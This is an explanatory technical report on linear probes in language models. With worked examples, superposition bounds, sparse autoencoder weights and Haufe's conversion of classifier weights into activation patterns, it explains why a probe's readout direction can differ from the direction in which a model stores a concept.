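# When a probe's readout direction differs from where a model stores information

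## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt looks like a test. Training gives the probe one weight for each number in the network's internal state. Together the weights form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of possible states. The probe uses this direction to read out the concept, but the model may store the concept along a different one.

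In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six concepts. The probes' weight vectors were almost at right angles to one another, but the average shifts in internal state that went with the six concepts lay mostly along a single line. Judging by the weights, we would conclude that the model keeps the concepts in six unrelated places, whereas the shifts would lead us to conclude that it keeps them in nearly the same place. Both measurements can be correct, because a probe's weights and a shift in the internal state are different things.

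### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In a large model, an activation has thousands of numbers. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its own output to whatever the earlier layers have left. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

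h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

where h is the activation, attention is the component that brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The sum has a practical consequence. Whatever one layer writes stays in the activation unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation mixes information the model still needs with leftovers from work it has already finished.

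The idea that concepts correspond to directions in such a space is older than transformers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to work on word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". The difference looked like a gender vector that one could add to any suitable word. The general claim now goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put it as a formula:

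h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each z is the strength of one concept in the text, and each a is that concept's representation direction, the vector that the model adds to the activation when the concept is present. We can't observe a directly, so we usually estimate it with the mean difference, δ, which is the average activation on examples that have the concept minus the average on examples that lack it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction this way, by taking the vector from the mean of false statements to the mean of true ones. If the examples with the concept also happen to be longer or more formal, δ will partly reflect length and formality.

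It is unclear how much of a model the hypothesis describes. Its strong version says that every concept is a direction, but Lee and colleagues list cases that do not fit, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on a spiral. The weak version says only that some concepts are directions, which hardly any finding could refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. By that standard, a "deception direction" is at most a direction in one model, at one layer, for one set of examples, rather than a property of language models in general.

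### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples with and without the concept and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. Li and colleagues, for instance, framed the same question as a benchmark item and as a casual request from a friend, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They fitted the probe to 80 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest.

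Their recipe, and the most common one, is logistic regression. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and squeezes the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w·h + c

The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The vector w is the readout direction, and c is a constant that moves the threshold. Training finds the w and c that minimise the sum, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, usually with an added penalty on large weights. Minimising this sum makes the correct labels as probable as possible, apart from the effect of the penalty. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained.

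The probe's training objective depends only on the labels and the probe's scores. An activation can move any distance at right angles to the probe's weight vector w without changing its score. The objective does not include the direction in which the concept shifts the activations, or what later layers do with them.

Researchers then score the probe on the test examples. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so changing c or scaling w by a positive number doesn't affect it. Changing the direction of w can affect it, but different directions can also give the same AUROC. Suppose that two numbers in the activation always share the same value, t, and that t is high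 when the concept is present. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all give every example the score t, so the three probes have the same AUROC. Yet the concept moves the activation along (1, 1), and none of the probes points that way. A penalty on large weights would favour equal weights, which do point along (1, 1), but this preference comes from the training method, and the data alone give no reason for it.

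The numbers in real activations also vary together, though seldom so neatly, and covariance measures how much. Two numbers have positive covariance if they tend to be above their averages on the same examples, and negative covariance if one tends to be high where the other is low. A covariance matrix, Σ, lists the covariance of every pair of numbers, with each number's variance, a measure of its spread, on the diagonal. How well a probe separates two classes depends on the gap between their average scores, which equals w·δ, and on the scatter of scores within each class. Covariance affects that scatter, because the variance of a class's scores is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix for that class. A probe can improve by widening the gap or by reducing the scatter.

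### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. For vectors u and v, it is the dot product u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the example above, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, although they are interchangeable as probes.

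A weight vector is also hard to compare with a shift. Both are lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects, because they respond differently to a change of units. If we multiply the second number in every activation by ten, a shift of (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while a probe with weights (1, 1) needs new weights of (1, 0.1) to give the same scores. The cosine between the shift and the weights falls from 1 to about 0.2, even though the probe's predictions stay the same.

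The model's own coordinates do not help much in choosing a measure of similarity at the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If one applies any invertible linear transformation to the activations there, and a compensating one to the vectors that turn activations into words, every next-word probability stays the same. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it does not single out the ordinary cosine as the right measure.

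Yao and colleagues make this objection most strongly for the query and key vectors inside attention, which the architecture allows to be transformed in this way. It does not allow the same freedom for the running sum passed from layer to layer, where most probing takes place. A cosine there can still be meaningful, but it depends on an assumption about geometry that its user should state.

### How probing began

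Probing predates the language models researchers now apply it to. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes perhaps the earliest studies to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The name came a year later from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier, which they called a "probe", to each layer of a network. They compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many points at once.

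Alain and Bengio reason that passing an image through more layers cannot add information about what the image shows, but can put that information into a more convenient form. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger. A linear probe measures this kind of convenience. Its score reflects how easily a weighted sum can separate the classes at a given layer, not how much information the layer contains.

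Between 2016 and 2019, researchers asked the same question about language models, using properties such as sentence length and part of speech instead of image classes. Their terms became less precise. Belinkov cites some papers that took high accuracy as evidence of how the model performs its task. Others took it as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of a property, often without defining the word, and "stores" and "encodes" are just as imprecise.

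### Four meanings of "where the model stores a concept"

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation" of a concept: a common line along which activations differ, a direction for measuring the concept, and a direction for changing it. Research on deleting concepts from activations adds a fourth, and each of the four requires a different experiment.

Saying that a model stores a concept along a direction may mean that the activation shifts in that direction when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. This is the representation direction, a. The evidence for it comes from pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a sentence about a king of England and the same sentence about a queen. Averaging the shifts over pairs gives δ, and comparing them shows whether they share a direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026)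 counts a change in a concept as having a direction only if every such pair shifts the activation by a multiple of one fixed vector. A probe can succeed even when this condition fails. If changing the concept always adds 1 to the first number in the activation but changes the other numbers differently for each pair, a probe that reads only the first number can be perfectly accurate even though the shifts point in different directions.

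The phrase can also mean a direction for reading the concept, which is a vector w such that w·h is close to z, the concept's strength. Garg and colleagues, who write the probe's vector as b, call the existence of such a vector linear accessibility and distinguish it from linear representation. A model may have a vector a for every concept even though linear probes cannot read all of the concepts accurately. Where both vectors exist, they may point in different directions. Accessibility can be tested in the usual way, by training a probe and scoring it on fresh examples.

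A stricter meaning is the part of the activation that contains all the information about a concept, so that none is left after deleting it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) starts from the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all the information about a concept such as grammatical number lies in a linear subspace, a flat slice of the space that can have several dimensions. To test a candidate subspace, researchers delete it and train a new probe on what remains. The two-number example shows why one probe is not enough to find the subspace, since deleting the first number doesn't affect a probe that reads the second. Even if the new probe fails, a more flexible classifier might still recover the concept, because the probe tests only linear readout.

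The last direction is the used direction, the one that later layers act on. Only an intervention can establish it. Researchers change the activation along the direction while the model is running and check whether the output changes. They may add a vector, which is known as steering, or copy the component along that direction from a run on a different input. Park and colleagues say the added vector should change the target concept and leave the others alone. Researchers can also delete the direction and then train a new probe to test what is still readable, or measure the model's behaviour to test what it was using. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour may survive the deletion if the model has a second copy of the information or another route to the same output, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the direction was unused.

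A probe's accuracy is direct evidence of readability, but not of the other three. Belinkov attributes this limit to the experimental procedure, in which researchers train the model, record its activations, and then train the probe on the recordings without involving the model's original task. A linear probe is still a fair test of what information is available to the rest of the model, because the components of the next layer also begin by taking weighted sums of the activation and could therefore pick up in one step whatever the probe can read. But recorded activations can't show whether any later layer has weights that do this, since information that no later layer uses can be just as easy to read as information the model is about to use.

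## How separate readouts can recover concepts stored in overlapping directions

The sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ has a shorter form, x = Az. Here x is the activation, z is the list of concept strengths in a text, and A is a matrix with the representation directions a₁ to aₘ as its columns. A linear probe for concept i multiplies the activation by a readout direction bᵢ. Since the activation is a sum, so is the probe's score:

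bᵢ·x = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

If the strengths can vary freely, this score equals zᵢ in every case only when bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other concept j. When bᵢ·aⱼ is not 0, the presence of concept j raises or lowers the score for concept i, an effect Garg and colleagues call interference.

So each readout direction has to be perpendicular to the representation directions of all the other concepts. The representation directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another, and a concept's own readout and representation directions only have to be less than 90 degrees apart. A probe can therefore be exactly right about every text and still point well away from the direction in which its concept moves the activation. Noise in the activations can also cause this gap, but the gap can appear without noise.

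### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which a model uses to store how much a text is about cats and how happy it is. Let the representation direction for "cat" be a₁ = (1, 0) and the one for "happy" be a₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so each unit of happiness also moves the activation 0.8 units in the cat direction.

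A probe that reads "cat" along a₁ itself can rank a text without a cat above a text with one. A happy text with no cat in it has the activation (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.8 on this readout. A neutral text that mentions a cat in passing, with a cat strength of 0.5, scores only 0.5.

The exact readouts are b₁ = (1, −4/3) for "cat" and b₂ = (0, 5/3) for "happy". Cats do not affect the second number in the activation, which is always 0.6 times the happiness. Happiness also adds 0.8 times its strength to the first number. This is 4/3 of the second number, so subtracting it leaves only the cat strength. On the happy text without a cat, b₁ gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. On a text with a happiness of 1 and a cat strength of 0.5, the activation is (1.3, 0.6), so b₁ gives 0.5 and b₂ gives 1.

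The cat probe thus puts its larger weight on a number unrelated to cats, so someone who used the weights to locate "cat" in the model would look in the wrong place. The two readouts have a cosine of −0.8, which wrongly suggests that the model treats cats and happiness as near opposites, when the two representation directions have a cosine of 0.8. Each concept's own a and b have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

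The difference also matters for changing the activation. Adding a₁ raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding b₁ raises the cat reading by about 2.8 and lowers the happy reading by about 2.2.

### Six concepts on nearly the same line

With two concepts in two dimensions, only one pair of readouts is exact. When an activation has more dimensions than concepts, there are many. Take six concepts with the representation directions

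aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a*

where c₁ to c₆ and a* are seven perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every concept moves the activation a little in a direction of its own and three times as far in a shared direction, a*. Any two of the six representation directions have a cosine of 0.9.

Despite this overlap, we can read all six concepts exactly. The vector cᵢ does it, because cᵢ·aᵢ = 1 and cᵢ is perpendicular to the other five representation directions. A slightly shorter vector also works, and is the shortest one that does:

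bᵢ = (46cᵢ − 9 × the sum of the other five c's + 3a*) / 55

Training with a penalty on large weights favours short vectors like these. If the activation has an eighth dimension, b*, that none of these concepts affects, then cᵢ + 3b* is also exact, because the activation is always zero along b*.

| Readout for concept i | Length | Cosine between two readouts | Cosine with its own aᵢ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
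| Shortest exact readout | 0.91 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| cᵢ | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| cᵢ + 3b* | 3.16 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All three give every text the same scores and belong to the same six representation directions. The middle row resembles what Li and colleagues measured for their six concepts, where the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular but the shifts lay mostly along one line. The example shows that these two findings are compatible, though Li and colleagues' model need not have this exact structure.

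Exact readouts require that no representation direction be a weighted sum of the others. If one were, any vector perpendicular to the others would also be perpendicular to it. This limits exact readout to d concepts in a space of d dimensions.

### More concepts than dimensions

A language model probably has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. The superposition hypothesis is that it stores them in directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between concepts. The interference is tolerable because the concepts are sparse, meaning that any one text involves only a few of them.

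*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store and recover concepts in overlapping directions. The networks were trained to compress artificial inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each input consisted of features, which correspond to concepts here, and each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. When most features were active at once, a network stored only the most important ones, as many as it had dimensions, in perpendicular directions. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by placing pairs of features in exactly opposite directions.

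The opposite pairs work because the network's last step is a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With two features on one line, the activation holds only the difference between their strengths. If just one feature is present, the sign shows which, and ReLU turns the other feature's negative reading into zero. If both are present, they partly cancel and the network makes an error, but this is rare because the features are sparse.

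This toy model can't show a gap between the direction that stores a concept and the direction that reads it, because the network uses the same vector to store and read each feature. Elhage and colleagues understandably chose this design partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction corresponds to a feature, but that ambiguity is the subject of this report.

Garg and colleagues let a concept's readout vector differ from its representation direction. They ask how many dimensions, d, a model needs for m concepts if at most k of them are present at once, every strength lies between −1 and 1, and every linear readout must come within some error ε of the true strength. They show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary for any choice of representation directions and readouts.

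The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses a random vector with entries of plus or minus 1/√d both to store each concept and to read it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With enough dimensions, no pair interferes by more than ε/k, so k concepts together cannot change a reading by more than ε. For a million concepts, ten present at once and an error of up to 0.5, the proof's formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. Two million concepts would need only about 1,100 more. With a million concepts but twenty present at once, the total would be about 88,000, so the number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many concepts a text combines. These figures cover the worst case, in which all the interference pushes the reading in the same direction. Fewer dimensions would be enough for most texts.

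The proof of the lower bound starts from the m-by-m table of all products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and all the others close to 0. But the table's rank, or number of independent rows, can't exceed d, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every sufficiently large group of concepts and find that interfering pairs must be common. A counting argument then shows that some concept has at least 2k strong interferers. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and a text that contains those k concepts produces an error larger than ε.

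Nonlinear methods need far fewer dimensions. Results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, show that order k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the method can search for the smallest set of strengths that reproduces the activation. Doubling k then roughly doubles the dimensions needed, whereas it roughly quadruples them for linear probes. For a range of sizes between these two requirements, every concept has a representation direction and the activation determines every strength exactly, yet no set of linear probes can read all the concepts. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. The bound on linear probes applies to reading every concept under the worst combinations, though, so a probe for a particular concept may still work well.

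Garg and colleagues show that ReLU does not do much to help the model's own components escape this limit, even though it removed some interference in the toy networks. Their lower bound has the same form when concepts are either present or absent and the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The bound therefore also applies to a readout that adds a constant to a weighted sum and then applies any function that always increases with its input.

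The last row of the table above also carries over to this crowded setting. If c₁ to cₘ are nearly perpendicular random vectors, Garg and colleagues set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

where λ fixes how large the shared parts are. With λ = 3, each concept's own two directions have a cosine of about 0.1. Any two representation directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readouts. With λ = 10 the figures are about 0.01 and 0.99. The number of dimensions needed is still of order k² log m. In fact the shared parts need cost almost nothing. If we set aside one dimension for a* and another for b*, each product bᵢ·aⱼ is simply cᵢ·cⱼ, and the interference is the same as if the shared parts were not there.

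### Why the lengths of the vectors matter

A construction like this proves that a concept's two directions can be almost perpendicular. It does not make that likely in a trained model. Garg and colleagues find that the effect depends on the lengths of the vectors, for a reason that takes one line to state. A dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, so if bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, then

cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ = 1 / (length of aᵢ × length of bᵢ)

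When both lengths are 1, the cosine is 1 and the two directions coincide. In the cat example, the lengths are 1 and 5/3, so the cosine is 0.6. With λ = 3, both lengths are about 3.16, so the cosine is 0.1.

The theorem also allows for error. If no vector is longer than γ and every reading is within ε of the truth, the cosine between a concept's two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ goes to 1 and ε to 0, each concept's two directions merge into one, perpendicular to those of all the other concepts. People often have this picture in mind when they speak of "the" direction for a concept, but it can fail when the vectors are only slightly longer. With every vector at length 1.1, two concepts can have exact readouts while the cosine between their representation directions is 0.56.

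The length of a probe's readout is therefore evidence about whether its direction differs from the one in which the concept is stored. To check, we can rescale the probe's weight vector w so that w·δ = 1, where δ is the shift between the class means, and multiply the lengths of w and δ. The rescaling is necessary because the raw length of the weights depends on the training penalty and on how cleanly the classes separate. A product near 1 means that the probe points along the shift. For the shortest readouts in the six-concept example, the product is 2.9, and only about 12 per cent of the squared length of each shift lies along its readout.

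The product of the two lengths is the reciprocal of the cosine, so it adds nothing new for someone who has both vectors. The theorem is more useful for testing the assumption that the two directions agree. Anyone who assumes this needs a reason to think that the model keeps both vectors short. Short readouts have the clear advantage of amplifying noise less. If every number in the activation carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in the reading is proportional to the length of b. In the cat example, this noise is 5/3 of what it would be if the two concepts had perpendicular directions of length 1. The argument for a short a is less simple, because a large shared component doesn't affect a readout that is perpendicular to it.

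### Encoder and decoder weights

Researchers meet the same pair of vectors in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The encoder gives dictionary entry i a strength

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + a constant)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, usually plus another constant. Training makes the rebuilt activation close to the original while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

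The encoder vector eᵢ corresponds to bᵢ because it reads the concept, and the decoder vector dᵢ corresponds to aᵢ because it writes it. Garg and colleagues say this difference has caused some confusion about which set of weights holds the "true" feature vectors. On their account, neither set is truer than the other, because each concept has one vector of each kind. If a dictionary contained the cat and happy directions from the example above, their decoder vectors would look almost identical and their encoder vectors almost opposite. The encoder vector is the one to use for detecting an entry, and the decoder vector the one to add when steering towards it.

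Many sparse autoencoders fix the length of every decoder vector at 1. If the strengths are also roughly right, a long encoder vector suggests that the entry's encoder and decoder directions are far apart. This is only a rough guide, because the constant, the ReLU and the pressure towards zero all distort the strengths. A decoder vector estimates a representation direction only if its dictionary entry matches a concept that the model uses.

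### How much real networks mix concepts

This geometry assumes x = Az, so a stronger concept produces a longer shift, and two concepts together produce the sum of their shifts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt challenges both assumptions. He trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on its length when added. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

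Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so finding them doesn't show that a model stores its own concepts this way. He replies that mean differences are odd objects too, and that anyone who considers them more natural should define "natural" and defend the definition. That challenge seems fair, though the experiments are better evidence of how later layers respond to an added vector than of how earlier layers store a concept. He grants that some directions may be truly linear. The model x = Az is still enough to prove that readout and representation can differ, but it doesn't justify assuming that a direction found in a real network has the same meaning at every length.

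How much concepts overlap in real networks is an empirical question, and in late 2026 researchers debated it mainly in terms of neurons. A neuron here is one unit in an MLP, which computes a single number from the incoming activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that the neuron multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the running sum that passes from layer to layer. Neurons therefore have their own reading and writing sides. Many neurons fire on inputs that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity, and for years superposition was the leading explanation.

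In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped to find some of the early examples, the best known of which is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The last layer of that model had almost no interpretable neurons, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of its neurons were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

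Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak firings one includes. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and the 90 per cent figure could both be right, because people could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what they compute together.

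*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, provides the most relevant evidence for the gap between reading and writing. It examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John, and it writes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron can evidently respond to inputs that seem unrelated and still have a clear effect on the output.

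Other researchers have studied how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts on each pass, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

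That result comes from one favourable model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent. As models in the Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the separate claim that each neuron has one main job.

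Neurons that each respond to a single concept would not show that a model stores its concepts in perpendicular directions, because *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, as that paper's title says. Two concepts stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, yet each of the two coordinates depends on both concepts. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the running sum between layers, where they need more space, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

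Most probes read from the running sum, and the neuron counts support Linsefors on this point. In the largest Gemma 3 model, an activation has a few thousand numbers, but about 286,000 neurons across all layers contribute to the model's predictions on a typical token. Each neuron has its own fixed output vector. Some of these vectors surely write the same concept, and later layers may erase what earlier ones wrote, but so many vectors can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, even if each neuron has a clear job.

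## Why training moves a probe away from the concept's own direction

When stored concepts overlap, a probe's readout direction usually has to differ from the representation direction to keep other concepts from affecting its reading. Noise has the same effect, even if the model stores only one concept. A probe is more accurate if it subtracts some of the noise from its reading, which requires weights on numbers that carry the noise, whether or not those numbers also carry the concept.

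### A number that carries only noise

Suppose that an activation has two numbers,

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

where s is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is normally distributed noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. In a language model, n could be anything that varies between texts independently of the concept, including another concept. Happiness was the noise for the cat probe in the earlier example.

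Changing the concept moves x₁ by 2 and doesn't change x₂, so the mean difference is δ = (2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads along this direction, but its AUROC is only 0.76 because the average scores of the two classes are 2 apart and the noise also has a standard deviation of 2. A probe that reads only x₂ does no better than guessing. But x₁ − x₂ equals s on every example, so a probe with weights (1, −1) classifies every example correctly.

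This perfect probe points 45 degrees away from δ and puts as much weight on x₂ as on x₁. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor because it carries no information about the label by itself but improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Removing x₂ and retraining the probe would lower the AUROC from 1 to 0.76, which would make x₂ look as if it carried the concept even though it doesn't.

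Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same example with two brain sensors and a heartbeat as the noise. They conclude that large weights on both sensors show only that at least one of them picks up the signal. In another example, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two numbers has a strong negative correlation. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the larger weight is on the number whose average is the same for both classes. Both weights are positive because the noise tends to have opposite signs in the two numbers, so adding them cancels it. Neither the size nor the sign of a weight reliably shows how the concept affects that number.

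### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists, who often assumed that large classifier weights marked the brain regions involved in a task. They warn that a surgeon who relied on those weights could cut in the wrong place. To avoid this mistake, they distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly each sensor reflects that signal. A probe's readout direction is a filter, and its activation pattern estimates the representation direction.

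The conversion from one to the other is short. Let ŝ = w·x be the probe's score, with all averages subtracted. We want a vector a that splits the activation into a part that follows the score and a remainder, e, that is uncorrelated with it:

x = aŝ + e

Now take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The remainder drops out. The left side becomes Σw, because ŝ is itself the weighted sum w·x, and the right side becomes a times the variance of ŝ. So

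a = Σw / variance of ŝ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. Only the direction usually matters, so people often write the pattern simply as a = Σw. Haufe and colleagues prove that no other vector satisfies the condition, and they give a version for several filters at once. Each entry of a is a slope, the average rise in one number of the activation when the probe's score rises by 1. The formula also guarantees that w·a = 1, the condition that exact readouts met in the earlier examples.

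In the two-number example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives the pattern (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Its x₂ entry is 0, so the pattern points along δ.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from a grid of 64 sensors. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets and compared the true layout of the signal with the weights of logistic regression. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the kind of penalty. Converting the weights to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal. These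 weights were statistically significant, as one should expect, because a weight that cancels noise is reliably different from zero.

They also checked this on real data. The electrical activity of a small patch of brain spreads through the head in a way physics describes well, so a correct pattern should look like the field of such a patch. For five components of one volunteer's resting rhythm, the field of the best-fitting single source had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 with the pattern, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filter. A language model's activations have no comparable constraint, because any direction is physically possible.

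If some noise remains in the score, a pattern computed from that score will include the numbers that carry the noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

### Why Fisher's discriminant leads back to the mean difference

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936, shows how noise determines a probe's direction. It looks for a large gap between the average scores of the two classes, w·δ, compared with the scatter of the scores within each class, wᵀΣ_pool w. Here Σ_pool is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, weighted by class size. The length of w doesn't matter, so we can fix the gap at 1 and look for the w with the least scatter. At that point the gradient of the scatter, 2Σ_pool w, must be a multiple of the gradient of the gap, which is δ. Up to its length, the best readout is therefore

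w = Σ_pool⁻¹δ

Logistic regression without a penalty estimates the same direction when both classes are normally distributed and have the same covariance.

The inverse matrix divides the component of δ along each principal axis of the data by the variance along that axis. A direction in which the classes differ only slightly can therefore get more weight than one in which they differ a lot, if the activations vary much less along the first. The angle between w and δ is always below 90 degrees but can come close. If the largest variance along any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine of the angle can be as low as 2√κ / (1 + κ), which is about 0.2 for κ = 100.

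Converting Fisher's weights into a pattern undoes the division, since Σ_pool w = δ. Using the covariance of all the examples together, as the formula for the pattern does, makes no difference to the direction. If p is the share of examples with the concept, then

Σ = Σ_pool + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

and the last term, multiplied by w, adds only another multiple of δ. The pattern of Fisher's discriminant is thus always proportional to the mean difference.

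Training this kind of probe and then converting its weights gives the same vector as simply subtracting two averages. Because the algebra guarantees that the pattern and the mean difference agree, their agreement is not additional evidence for the direction. Haufe and colleagues similarly write that, for Fisher's discriminant and ordinary least squares, the pattern their method produces is no easier to interpret than an analysis of each sensor on its own. The conversion is more useful to someone who has a probe's weights and suitable activations but not the labels.

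### What a penalty on the weights does

Researchers rarely use Fisher's formula without a correction. With thousands of numbers in an activation and only a few hundred examples, Σ_pool has no inverse. It has none in the two-number example either, because within each class x₁ and x₂ vary in perfect step. The usual solution is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and amounts to adding a constant, λ, to every variance on the diagonal of the matrix:

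w = (Σ_pool + λI)⁻¹δ

In the two-number example, this gives weights proportional to (4 + λ, −4). The table shows what happens as the penalty grows.

| λ | Weights, up to length | AUROC | Angle between weights and δ | Angle between pattern and δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 45° | 0° |
| 1 | (5, −4) | 1.00 | 39° | 24° |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.92 | 27° | 34° |
| 16 | (5, −1) | 0.81 | 11° | 37° |
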